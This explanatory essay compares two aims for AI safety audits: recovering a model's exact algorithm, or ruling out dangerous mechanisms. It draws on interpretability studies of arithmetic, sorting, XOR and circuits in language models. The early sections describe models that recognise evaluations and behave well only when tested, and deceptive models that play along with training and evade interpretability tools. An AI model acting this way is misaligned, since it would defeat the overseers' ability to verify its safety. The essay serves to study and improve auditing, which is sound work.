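# Should a Safety Audit Recover a Model's Exact Algorithm or Rule Out Dangerous Mechanisms?

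## What are the two aims an audit could have?

A safety audit examines a trained AI model to support a claim about its safety, such as that it will not help someone build a weapon or that it does not pursue a goal hidden from its users. Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers design the process that sets the weights but not the procedure that the finished network follows, so an auditor has no design to compare the network with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand this procedure.

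The auditor can study the model from outside, by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs, or from inside, by measuring and altering the values that its units take. Work on the inside belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by its internal computation. In this work, the auditor can aim for exact recovery, which means identifying the specific algorithm the model uses, or for exclusion, which means showing that the model contains no mechanism of a stated class. A mechanism is a part of the internal computation that causes some behaviour, such as lying to users.

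### Why good behaviour in tests does not settle the matter

Most of the evidence for current safety claims comes from behavioural tests, which can cover only a finite number of requests. If a model has refused ten thousand dangerous requests, the tester still has to infer how it will respond to others. That kind of inference is sound enough for many products because they don't react to being tested, but a language model may.

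Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the difficulty formally. Let E be a test procedure, and let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what governs the model's behaviour: under θ it behaves well everywhere, and under θ′ it behaves well only when some cue suggests a test. If P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D) for every data set D that E can produce, the results cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. A model with a perfect score then belongs to a class of models that behave alike under E, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. The result assumes that the model can pick up cues correlated with testing and that the evaluator sees only behaviour. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever a prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when prompts with the same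 meaning lacked those signs. On this view, tests are still useful because they find failures and bound behaviour within the tested range.

The assumption about cues looks realistic for recent models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families. The benchmark measures how well models can recognise evaluations when asked, but not how often they raise the question unasked or whether they then act differently.

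Testers can respond by trying harder to draw out bad behaviour, but the position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that a model which suppresses a property during evaluation can produce the same observed behaviour as a model without it. Tests can also miss unsafe behaviour when the model suppresses nothing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose outputs match those of a safe one except under an internal condition that arises rarely on test data but often in real use.

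Measurements inside a model can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks of noisy units, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. For every input, their outputs at a fixed delay have identical probabilities, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the networks apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Real models are much larger, and auditors don't start with a list of two candidates, but the example shows why they want access to a model's internals.

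### Four levels of description

"What the model does" can mean several things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compute the absolute value of a number as a test case, and this network is small enough to illustrate all of these meanings.

The input-output function is the table of results: 2 gives 2, and −3 gives 3. Behavioural tests sample this table.

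The algorithm is the sequence of intermediate steps by which the model turns inputs into outputs, stated apart from the weights that carry it out. Many algorithms share one table. A program could inspect the sign of x and flip it if it is negative. It could square x and take the positive root. Or it could add the positive part of x to the positive part of −x:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

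A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour. Elhage and colleagues' network had three inputs and six hidden units. After training, each input had two units of its own, one for its positive side and one for its negative side. The circuit for the first input is therefore its two units and their connections.

The last description is the weights. In the simplest version, the two incoming weights are 1 and −1 and both outgoing weights are 1. Doubling the first incoming weight and halving the matching outgoing one changes nothing else, because ½ · ReLU(2x) = ReLU(x). Elhage and colleagues note that every hidden unit can be rescaled this way. An auditor with full access knows all the weights exactly from the start, but they are the least readable of the four descriptions.

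To claim that a network runs a certain algorithm, auditors must also specify where each step takes place, so from here on an "explanation" means an algorithm together with a mapping from its steps to parts of the network. Auditors check an explanation by changing the network's internal states. For example, on the input −3, the first unit holds 0, the second holds 3, and the output is 3. If auditors overwrite the first unit with 5, the output becomes 8. The addition algorithm, with 5 in place of its first intermediate result, also gives 5 + 3 = 8. Causal alignment means that changing matching internal states has the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

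The sign-flipping algorithm fails the same kind of test. If some unit or group of units stored the sign of x, an auditor could copy its value from a run on 2 into a run on −3, and the network would then leave −3 unflipped and output −3. But ReLU units never hold negative values and both outgoing weights are positive, so no such copying can produce a negative output. The sign-flipping algorithm therefore matches the network's input-output table but does not describe how the network computes it.

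In a network with two units, the tests quickly reduce the number of candidate explanations. In larger networks, more than one explanation can pass every test an auditor has applied. The explanations that pass are the surviving explanations. Non-uniqueness means that a task has several algorithms or that a network has several explanations. A network is identifiable, relative to the accepted tests, when exactly one explanation survives.

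### Reading a routine and clearing a program

A payroll program shows how different the two aims are. One accountant wants to know how the program computes income tax. She reads the tax routine line by line, including its brackets, allowances and rounding rules, until she has recovered it exactly. Her colleague wants to know that the program never pays an account outside the company. Reading the tax routine doesn't help him, because the code that makes such a payment could be in the part that prints payslips or in a library that runs once a year.

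He may still finish first. Suppose every payment has to pass through one function that rejects any account missing from the staff list. He can read that function, confirm that no other code can reach the bank, and stop without reading the tax rules. If there is no such function, he has to read all the code. Training does not by itself give a neural network a single check that everything must pass through.

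A single example proves that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, but ruling out dangerous mechanisms requires showing that none of the model's candidate mechanisms is dangerous, and one overlooked exception makes that claim false. He and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an old language model with 144 attention heads (components that move information from one place in a text to another), completes a sentence with the right person's name. In five other models of the same architecture, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the answer. An auditor can show that a pair is enough by exhibiting that pair. In GPT-2 small no pair is enough, and that claim covers all 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Ruling out a dangerous mechanism could require checking more than pairs, because the mechanism might involve more than two heads.

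Ruling out dangerous mechanisms can rely on a less detailed description of each part of the model than exact recovery needs, but it has to cover every part. It is therefore not automatically the easier aim, even though it calls for a single yes or no rather than a full account. Exact recovery of the whole model would also show whether it contained a dangerous mechanism, provided the auditor knew what to look for. Exact recovery of one circuit leaves the rest of the model unexamined.

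### From Olah's mulligan to the worst case

Both aims are already present in Chris Olah's early account of auditing, from when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he warned was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. On this account, interpretability gives developers a mulligan (a free second shot in golf). Before release, they look at what the network has learned. If it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and train another. This holds as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

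Olah's team did not want its methods to depend on luck, and it measured progress with what it called the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out what was changed, without looking at the network's errors. The same design works for a hidden objective, which is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose. A planted objective is a hidden objective that researchers deliberately train into a model to test whether auditors can find it.

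Olah also held that something like reverse compilation, which turns a network into code that people can read, is possible. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network, so this would be exact recovery of a whole model. However, Hubinger reports that Olah expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer up to roughly human-level performance and increasingly alien after that.

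Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes the two kinds of question more sharply, as best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model and understanding it, such as working out what a certain attention head does. It is "best-case" because the researcher may start with whatever is easiest to interpret. Recovering the algorithm for one chosen task is best-case work. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the entire model, of the form "does X exist in the model anywhere?" Ruling out a dangerous mechanism is worst-case by definition. Hubinger regards safety as mainly a worst-case property, since it requires that no part of the model be dangerous.

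Hubinger orders eight problems, starting with best-case inspection of a trained model, which he thought most tractable. Worst-case inspection comes fourth for non-deceptive models and seventh for deceptive ones, meaning models that play along with training in order to look aligned. A deceptive model might rarely think about deception, or might commit itself to good behaviour until something very unusual happens. It could do either without knowing how its weights encode its thoughts. Hubinger notes that an auditor whose tools work only on non-deceptive models cannot use them to find out whether a model is deceptive, and so cannot tell whether the tools apply. The auditor would need some other way to check Olah's condition.

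One way around this is what Hubinger calls precursor checking, in which an auditor looks for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and shows that the model lacks it. The argument works only if deception does require that precursor. All of this is one researcher's forecast from 2022, and he expected parts of it to be wrong, but the distinction does not depend on his ranking.

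To search a whole model, an auditor needs to know what units to search. Elhage and colleagues describe the ability to enumerate every feature of a network (roughly, every concept it represents) as a "universal quantifier" over its computation. If each neuron stood for one feature, an auditor could go down the list of neurons. But their toy networks often stored more features than they had neurons, which they call superposition, and this means it is not easy to know even how many features there are. They add that it would be better to claim that "deceptive behaviour" features take no part in certain circuits than to claim that the model has no such features, because a model that represents the world will represent lies too.

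Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. Reverse engineering splits the network into components and tries to determine what each one does. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept, such as deception, and looks for components that correspond to it. One advantage of the concept-based approach for ruling out dangerous mechanisms is that even a crude detector, which cannot distinguish recognising deception from committing it, may still catch a model that is deceiving, though with some false alarms. But a search that finds nothing proves a mechanism is absent only if it would have found that mechanism had it been present, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that it is difficult to validate whether the learned features capture every worrying pattern of reasoning.

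### Feasibility, cost and evidential value

We can compare the two aims on three measures. Feasibility is whether any procedure could establish the claim with the access the auditor has. Resource use is how much labour and computation, and how many experiments, the procedure takes. Evidential value is how far the result should change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk.

He and colleagues give the first two an exact form for claims that an auditor tests by experiment. Let D* be the information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false, under the best choice of experiments. An auditor can certify the claim exactly when D* is above zero, and a procedure that is sure to do so with error probability at most α then needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With α at 5 per cent, that is about 300 trials if D* is 0.01 and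 about 3,000 if D* is 0.001. For the looped network and its chain-like twin, input-output trials at the fixed delay give D* = 0, so no number of them is enough. Partial access to the inside can also fail to distinguish mechanisms. With one unit in four unrecorded, He and colleagues found mechanisms that produced identical data even though they differed widely in how far their parts act as a whole. On seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits and about a mechanism for refusing requests, all much narrower than a claim that a model has no deceptive mechanism.

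If an audit aims for exact recovery, the strength of its evidence depends on how many explanations survive and whether they disagree about anything dangerous. If it aims for exclusion, the strength depends on its sensitivity, which is the probability that it raises an alarm when the dangerous mechanism is present, and its false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it raises one when the mechanism is absent. A clean result counts in a model's favour only to the extent that a dangerous model would have been less likely to produce it. Auditors can estimate sensitivity on models with planted objectives, but if those models don't try to evade the tools, the estimate may not hold for a model that does.

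## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network does its task well. If developers train again on the same data from different starting weights, they get another network that may be just as accurate. Because developers retrain and update their models, an auditor who has recovered one network's algorithm needs to know whether the other network uses it too. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that do arithmetic, where researchers can check every answer and inspect every unit.

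### Adding on a circle

A common test case is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic is modular addition with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition with p = 59. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, combine layers of ReLU units with layers of attention heads.

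Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that such a network can use what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that emerges in training. It then finds the coordinates of the summed angle by multiplying the coordinates of the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

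sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but doesn't multiply the inputs. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

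½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same correct answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. It can do so with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, subtracting absolute values roughly doubles the angle of the midpoint and turns the half-sum into the full sum. The score is then

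pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

If p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° from the next. To add 10 and 3, the clock algorithm adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30° and means 1. The midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses lies at 15°, and doubling that also gives 30°. For 7 and 6, which also add to 1, the clock algorithm adds 210° and 180° and again gets 390°. Their midpoint lies at 195°, on the same line but on the other side of the centre, and doubling it also gives 390°.

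Both algorithms get both sums right, but their scores differ. The clock score of the correct answer is 1 for each sum. The pizza score is 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 7 + 6, because the midpoint is much nearer the centre when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. Networks compensate for this by using several circles at once, with different values of k.

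The dependence on a − b therefore distinguishes the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they fixed as uniform. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio is close to 0 if the difference alone determines the score. It was 0.17 with uniform attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the uniform network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Both networks were always right, so an auditor who saw only their final answers could not have told them apart.

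Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions and found that networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. These two algorithms describe only some of the networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

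### Are the clock and the pizza really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they are not. They grouped all the first-layer units that respond to the same k and studied the shape that the group's values trace out as the inputs vary. Before its ReLU, each of these units computes approximately

cos(wa + φ<sub>L</sub>) + cos(wb + φ<sub>R</sub>),

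where the phases φ<sub>L</sub> and φ<sub>R</sub> shift the two waves. If the two phases match in every unit, the group's values form a flat disc, which is the disc of midpoints from the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The circle that the clock algorithm calls for cannot arise in either case.

They then downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group, and the group formed the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases lined up in almost the same way under ordinary and uniform attention. A torus formed only in networks that received the two inputs side by side without first adding them, and the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

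McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim of the same kind in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They trained transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers, on moduli spanning several orders of magnitude. They argue that all these networks follow an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each value of k favours numbers close to the right one on its own circle, which narrows down the answer less exactly than a remainder does, but the values together single out one answer. They predict that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number they counted in trained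 networks fits that prediction well.

This is good evidence that something recurs across training runs, at least for this task. But McCracken and colleagues describe a template, and they compare clock and pizza circuits to two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures. Under this template, a network uses a handful of circles, but which ones is left open. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open mathematical problems, Levine (2026) notes that for the wider family of tasks that includes modular addition, the corresponding choice varies with the random starting weights and nobody can yet predict it.

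Part of the dispute is therefore about how much detail an algorithm includes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results are strong evidence about the first layer because they examined one of the original clock networks. They also found that its units respond most strongly when the two inputs are close together, which was supposed to identify a pizza network. The two kinds of network therefore seem to differ in degree. But the two networks' scores still behave differently (0.17 versus 0.85), and an account that ignores this gap would predict those scores less well. Even the pizza account leaves out detail. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input and did not explain how the units carry it out. Two pizza networks could carry out that step differently.

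### Two ways to sort a list

Under each of the rival accounts of modular addition, the network gives the same answers. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (October 2026) found that networks with different starting weights can agree throughout training and then behave differently. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, changing only the starting weights and keeping the training data and its order fixed. The network writes out the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step it has to find the next larger number in the input. A single attention layer is enough for this in principle.

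Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the second attention layer in networks that sorted perfectly. Nearly all either kept their full accuracy or fell to almost zero. They call the solutions that keep their accuracy "single-stage" and those that lose it "two-stage". With numbers from 1 to 128 and the same scale of starting weights in both layers, 26 of 100 runs produced a two-stage solution.

That share was easy to change. Raising the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013 made every run two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 made every run single-stage. The two-stage solution was more common with a larger range of numbers, and the single-stage one was more common in wider networks. With numbers up to 256, all the trained networks of width 32 were two-stage, but none of width 80 were.

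On longer lists, the two-stage networks still sorted almost perfectly, but the single-stage networks did not. Gatmiry and colleagues trace the difference to the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 128, the average gap is 7.6 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 64, and in a list of 128 every gap is 1. Close neighbours are therefore rare in the training lists but common in longer ones.

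The single-stage networks handle close neighbours badly. At the training length, their first attention layer gives noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers at each step, and later parts of the network have to pick the right one. On lists eight times as long, that rises to 8.7 numbers. In the two-stage networks, the first layer gives noticeable weight to about 1.5 numbers at the training length and about 3.1 on the longer lists. It deals mostly with close neighbours, and the second layer takes over as gaps widen.

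For medium-sized gaps, Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer also gives the second layer an upper limit on where to attend. When they forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer's attention usually moved somewhere between the current number and the chosen one. This supports their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis.

Which solution works better depends on the task. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find the smallest of 16 numbers, with repeats allowed. Again some runs used the second attention layer and others didn't, but now the single-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks went wrong when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. The single-stage networks handled these lists better but did worse with duplicates. In a third task, making up a sum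 from coins, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better, though the split was less clear.

A solution's complexity does not predict how well it will generalise. Predicting that requires knowing which rare inputs the solution fails on and whether new conditions will make those inputs common.

The sorting result depends on the network's architecture. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every network in their comparison was single-stage and worked on longer lists. Networks with four layers learned four types of solution, and the mechanisms found in two-layer networks did not apply straightforwardly to them. It is unknown whether large models trained on ordinary text divide into types in a similar way.

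### What a new training run does to an audit

Suppose an auditor works out how one of the baseline sorting networks operates, and the developer then retrains it from new starting weights. The chance that the two networks have different types of solution is 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38 per cent. Accuracy on lists of 16 would not reveal the change. Levine makes the general point that a test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish between mechanisms that agree on that data, and that predicting behaviour on very different inputs requires knowing the algorithm.

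The same can happen with goals. Levine cites a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent had learned to move right, but this became apparent only when the coin was somewhere else.

Knowing the algorithm can also lead an auditor to failures that random testing would almost certainly miss. Gatmiry and colleagues trained some networks on lists of 32 numbers between 1 and 256. A random list of this kind has about a 10<sup>−39</sup> chance of consisting of 32 consecutive numbers. On such a list, two-stage networks made no mistakes and single-stage networks got 89 per cent of the steps right. An auditor who knows that a network confuses close neighbours can construct such a list directly.

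There is some evidence of similar variation outside toy arithmetic. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on image and tabular data, varying one source of randomness at a time. Equally accurate networks disagreed about individual cases, and changing the starting weights often caused more disagreement than changing the order of the data. Networks that gave the same answer could also differ in which input features seemed to matter. This doesn't establish that their internal mechanisms differ, because attribution methods only score each feature's importance. The sentence-completion results from He and colleagues come closer to establishing that, since GPT-2 small needed more attention heads than the five other models of its architecture.

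On the other side, Levine reports that Arditi and colleagues studied several publicly released chat models and found that in each one, a single direction in the internal states controls whether the model refuses a request. Adding the direction makes the model refuse, and subtracting it stops the refusal. This mechanism is relevant to safety, and it recurs in models far larger than the arithmetic networks. An auditor would still have to locate the direction in each model, but could start with a good idea of what to look for.

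An exclusion result from one network does not necessarily apply to others any better than an exact account does. Suppose an auditor shows that a sorting network contains no mechanism that depends on its second attention layer. The claim is true of 74 of the 100 baseline networks and false of the other 26. But a broader exclusion can hold across networks that learned different algorithms, even when a detailed account of one would be false of another. No network in the study could sort without its first attention layer, so an auditor who had ruled out a sorting mechanism that bypasses that layer in one network would have been right about all of them, without knowing which solution each had learned.

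Whether a mechanism will stay absent after retraining depends on why it is absent. A transformer with one attention layer cannot have a two-stage solution, however often developers retrain it. If the training recipe prevents the mechanism, the evidence is statistical. None of the 100 runs with larger starting weights in the first layer became two-stage, but a true rate of 3 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The evidence also applies only to that recipe, since a different width or range of numbers could change the rate. If the mechanism is absent because of the particular starting weights, the auditor can infer little about the next run without a bound that holds for every equally accurate model.

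Rechecking an exclusion claim may be quick when the auditor knows where the mechanism would have to be. For the sorting networks, it takes one test with the second attention layer switched off. Auditors don't know where deception would be in a language model, and none of these studies ruled out a mechanism in a model, retrained the model and checked again.

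## Can one network have several equally good explanations?

The sorting networks differed because training had given them different weights. But even if the weights are fixed and the auditor can read all of them, more than one explanation may pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list and test the candidate explanations, because methods for large models usually return only one.

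### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers who want to explain a network can start with the place where a computation happens or with the algorithm.

In a circuit-first search, they look for a circuit and then work out what each unit in it does. The test for the circuit is its circuit error. To measure it, they run the full network on every input and record its answers. They then delete everything outside the circuit, run what remains on the same inputs, and compare:

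circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs)

A circuit that disagrees with the network on one input out of four has an error of 0.25. A perfect circuit has an error of 0.

The next step is to interpret the circuit. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, every step of an algorithm is a logic gate, which turns 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An interpretation assigns each unit a gate and a boundary, with values on one side of the boundary counting as 0 and values on the other as 1. It passes if these 0s and 1s always match the gates' outputs.

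In an algorithm-first search, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that behave like its intermediate results. The test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures causal alignment. Take XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it is

A XOR B = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B).

Suppose an auditor suspects that a certain unit holds the intermediate result A AND B. The auditor runs the network on one input, the source, and records the unit's value. If the source is (1, 0), the recorded value should represent 0. The auditor then runs the network on another input, the base, but sets the unit to the recorded value. If the base is (1, 1), the network would normally output 0. Making the same swap in the algorithm changes A AND B from 1 to 0, so the algorithm computes 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1. If the network's output also changes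 to 1, the network matches the algorithm on this pair of inputs.

The auditor repeats this for every combination of base and source. With four inputs there are 16 combinations, and

IIA = (combinations on which network and algorithm agree) / (number of inputs)².

An IIA of 1 for every intermediate result means that the algorithm and the network are perfectly aligned on this test.

### An XOR network with 45,000 explanations

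For their main example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 with zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they tested only two candidate algorithms, and both aligned perfectly with the network. They found 159 perfect mappings that no other perfect mapping contains, which they call minimal.

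They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, which makes it easier to see where such numbers come from. One unit in the first layer has a high value when both inputs are 0, a middle value when one input is 1, and a low value when both are 1. If the boundary lies below the middle value, the unit computes "not both". If the boundary lies above it, the unit computes "neither". The other unit in that layer is ambiguous in the same way. In 12 of the interpretations the first unit computes "not both" and the second "neither", and in the other 12 the roles are reversed.

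The totals overstate how many distinct algorithms there are. Two of the 24 interpretations give formulas that differ only because one includes a redundant condition. The test for interpretations is also lenient, because it reads the units' values without changing them. The second network had 114,230 valid interpretations across 59 perfect circuits. But when Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and applied the interchange test, which intervenes on the network, only four had a perfect mapping.

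As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because these searches skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

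Giving a network more to do had the opposite effect. With three units per layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates the network had to compute at once rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network with more tasks to use its units more efficiently, leaving fewer spare for alternative circuits. Language models are far larger than these networks and do far more, so we can't predict from the two trends how many explanations a language model would have. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

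Méloux and colleagues doubt that accepting only the simplest explanation solves the problem. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject an entirely different account just because it uses one more unit. An auditor who accepts only the smallest circuit that reproduces the tested behaviour could also miss a mechanism that acts only on rare inputs, because that circuit leaves out whatever the test inputs did not need.

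More demanding tests can eliminate some rival explanations. Suppose two parallel paths in a network can each produce the answer. A circuit with either path alone has no error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that intervening on single components settles this case. If the first path were the whole explanation, disabling it in the full network would prevent correct answers, but the network still answers correctly through the second path.

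The result of the interchange test also depends on which mappings the auditor allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that without limits on the mapping, causal alignment can't distinguish the algorithm a network runs from others that solve the task. Limits make the test informative again, but they require an assumption about how the network stores information. If the network stores an intermediate result in a more complicated form than assumed, the auditor may reject the right algorithm.

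### Different places and different algorithms

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. These are separate problems for an auditor. Suppose a payroll program contains two copies of one tax routine. An accountant who has read either copy knows how the program computes tax, even without knowing which copy runs. But if the two routines have different rules, the accountant has to find out which one runs.

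So only uncertainty about the algorithm directly casts doubt on a claim about what the model computes. Uncertainty about where the algorithm runs matters when someone wants to remove a mechanism, because deleting one copy of a routine leaves the other working. It also matters when someone wants to rule out a mechanism, because they have to check every place it could be.

The XOR network has both kinds of non-uniqueness. Its 85 circuits differ in location, and the two candidate algorithms that aligned with the network perform different computations.

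### Many circuits in one language model

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can search several times and compare the results. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for GPT-2 on the name-completion task, in which a sentence mentions Mary and John, John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and shared only 96. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with all other connections set to zero. In 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

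The criterion in these searches was fairly weak, because a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also used a method that can apply a stricter criterion, which requires a circuit to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words. Under the stricter criterion, the lowest overlap between two of the method's circuits was 34 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under the weaker one. The stricter criterion therefore reduced the disagreement between circuits but did not remove it.

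Chen and colleagues also identified three connections that form a single path through the model. Disabling any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but disabling any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. An auditor who tested connections one at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered, so this kind of testing can miss redundancy.

The study compared the circuits' connections and accuracy but not their algorithms. Two circuits with little in common might still carry out the same steps in different components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this directly, using five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (weights) from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten other words and the same five words again, and then had to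 repeat the target. Makou and colleagues drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. Three searches for each condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. In every model the overlap was reliably higher within a band than between bands, so the models might seem to handle rare and common words by different mechanisms.

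Functional tests gave little support to that idea. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found for only one band. These additions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the common core and a full circuit. Repeated searches on the same band also produced circuits that worked equally well on each other's test data, although in the largest model only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits.

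They also swapped internal states between runs on words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. These figures come from late layers (layer 11 of 12 in one model), where the state already contains the answer. They show that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but are weaker evidence of how the models find it.

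The contents of the common core are better evidence of a single algorithm. Earlier researchers had described a copying method in which one attention head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads that showed this copying pattern belonged to the common core.

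Makou and colleagues ran a positive control to check that their tests could have detected different algorithms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling components directly confirmed that the rules depended on different parts of the model, and the circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent of their connections, compared with 79 per cent for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule.

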